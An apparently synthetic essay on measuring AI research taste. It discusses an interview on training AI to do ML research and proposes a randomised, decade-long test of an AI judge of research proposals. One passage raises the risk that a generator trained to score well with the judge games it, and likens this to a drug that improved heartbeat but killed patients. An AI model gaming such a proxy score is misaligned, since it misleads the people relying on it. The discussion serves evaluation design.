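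Suppose a new method would save a laboratory 100 hours of computing time if it works, and testing it takes five hours. If the method has a 20% chance of working, the test is worth 0.2 × 100 − 5 = 15 hours. If the chance is 2%, the test is worth −3 hours, and the laboratory should skip it. These estimated chances have to be well calibrated. To avoid the hot-stove effect, the laboratory should still run a random sample of the tests it would otherwise skip.

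Another participant began the exchange by arguing that taste has plenty of room to improve. The best researchers may learn about ten times as much per experiment as those at the 90th percentile, despite having similar brains and experience. But the gap in skill may be smaller than it looks, because the most successful people also tend to be lucky. In the model by Sinatra and colleagues, if its logarithms are natural ones, the best scientist in a million would average about five times as many citations per paper as one at the 90th percentile. That fivefold difference also includes advantages other than skill, such as being at a famous institution.

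Greenblatt says in *Ryan Greenblatt*, an August 2026 interview with Patel, that an AI system could practise by training models the size of GPT-2 on eight processors, or by making small changes to larger models. A company could also turn its own experiments into training tasks once it knew the results. He thinks machine learning suits this kind of training better than mathematics does in one respect, because a researcher trying to double the speed of training can see when they are halfway there.

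| Level | Results to learn from | Does the proposal reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Tens of thousands, within hours | Yes |
| Experiment | Many small ones, few at full scale | Yes for small experiments, less directly for large ones |
| Project | Far fewer, some with a measurable goal | Partly |
| Multi-year agenda | Almost none | Only if skill carries over from the other levels |

Greenblatt calls decisions about large experiments the least verifiable part of AI research, because a company gets only a few tries. He expects skill from smaller experiments to transfer well enough to large ones. Models are already getting better at predicting the results of small experiments, but this doesn't show how well that skill transfers.

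Patel doubts that it will carry over to new ways of thinking about a problem. Scaling laws, for example, came from asking how to divide computation between parameters and data, and verifying that such a question is useful takes longer than lowering a small model's loss. Greenblatt replies that the important ideas in machine learning are simple, and that getting the details right is the bigger bottleneck. He thinks researchers could have trained GPT-3 to reason step by step, with interesting results in mathematics, if they had scaled the method up and tuned it well. This suggests that experimental taste matters. But if the method could have worked years earlier, strategic taste would have been valuable too, because somebody had to decide that the method was worth the effort.

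At the top two levels, predicting results is not enough, because a system must also judge which results are worth having. It might predict exactly how much each data filter would improve a small model's Zulu and still have no basis for deciding whether anyone should spend a year on small languages.

### What a decisive test would need

A convincing test of strategic taste would start with real proposals that nobody has carried out. An AI judge would score them, and the organisers would hide the scores from the researchers, funders and later evaluators. The organisers would then give equal budgets to a random selection of the plausible proposals, including some the judge scored low. This would rule out hindsight and prevent a high score from attracting the money or attention that makes a project succeed.

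If 20% of the judge's favourites and 10% of the others eventually had a major impact, the organisers would need about 200 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to follow the projects for at least ten years and look at other evidence besides citations, such as use in other fields, products built on the work and expert assessments with the authors' names hidden.

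The test should also include ideas from a generator trained to get high scores from the judge, and ideas from the same generator without that training. A judge that ranks people's proposals well might still be a harmful training target. Similarly, a regular heartbeat predicted survival, but the drug that produced it killed patients.

A quicker and cheaper version would train a language model only on text written before a cutoff such as 2005, then have it rank papers from that year. The outcomes are already known but would be absent from its training text. However, the model would have less text to learn from, and the test would cover only projects that people chose, funded and published. The test also couldn't show what happens when a generator is optimised against the model's rankings.

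The randomised test would be useful before its final results came in. The organisers could build a surrogate index from older projects, use it to forecast the new projects' outcomes after two and five years, and later check the forecasts. If the forecasts proved accurate, laboratories could use the index to learn from later projects sooner. They would still need to follow a new group of projects every few years, because an index that worked for research started in 2027 might not work for projects started in 2037.
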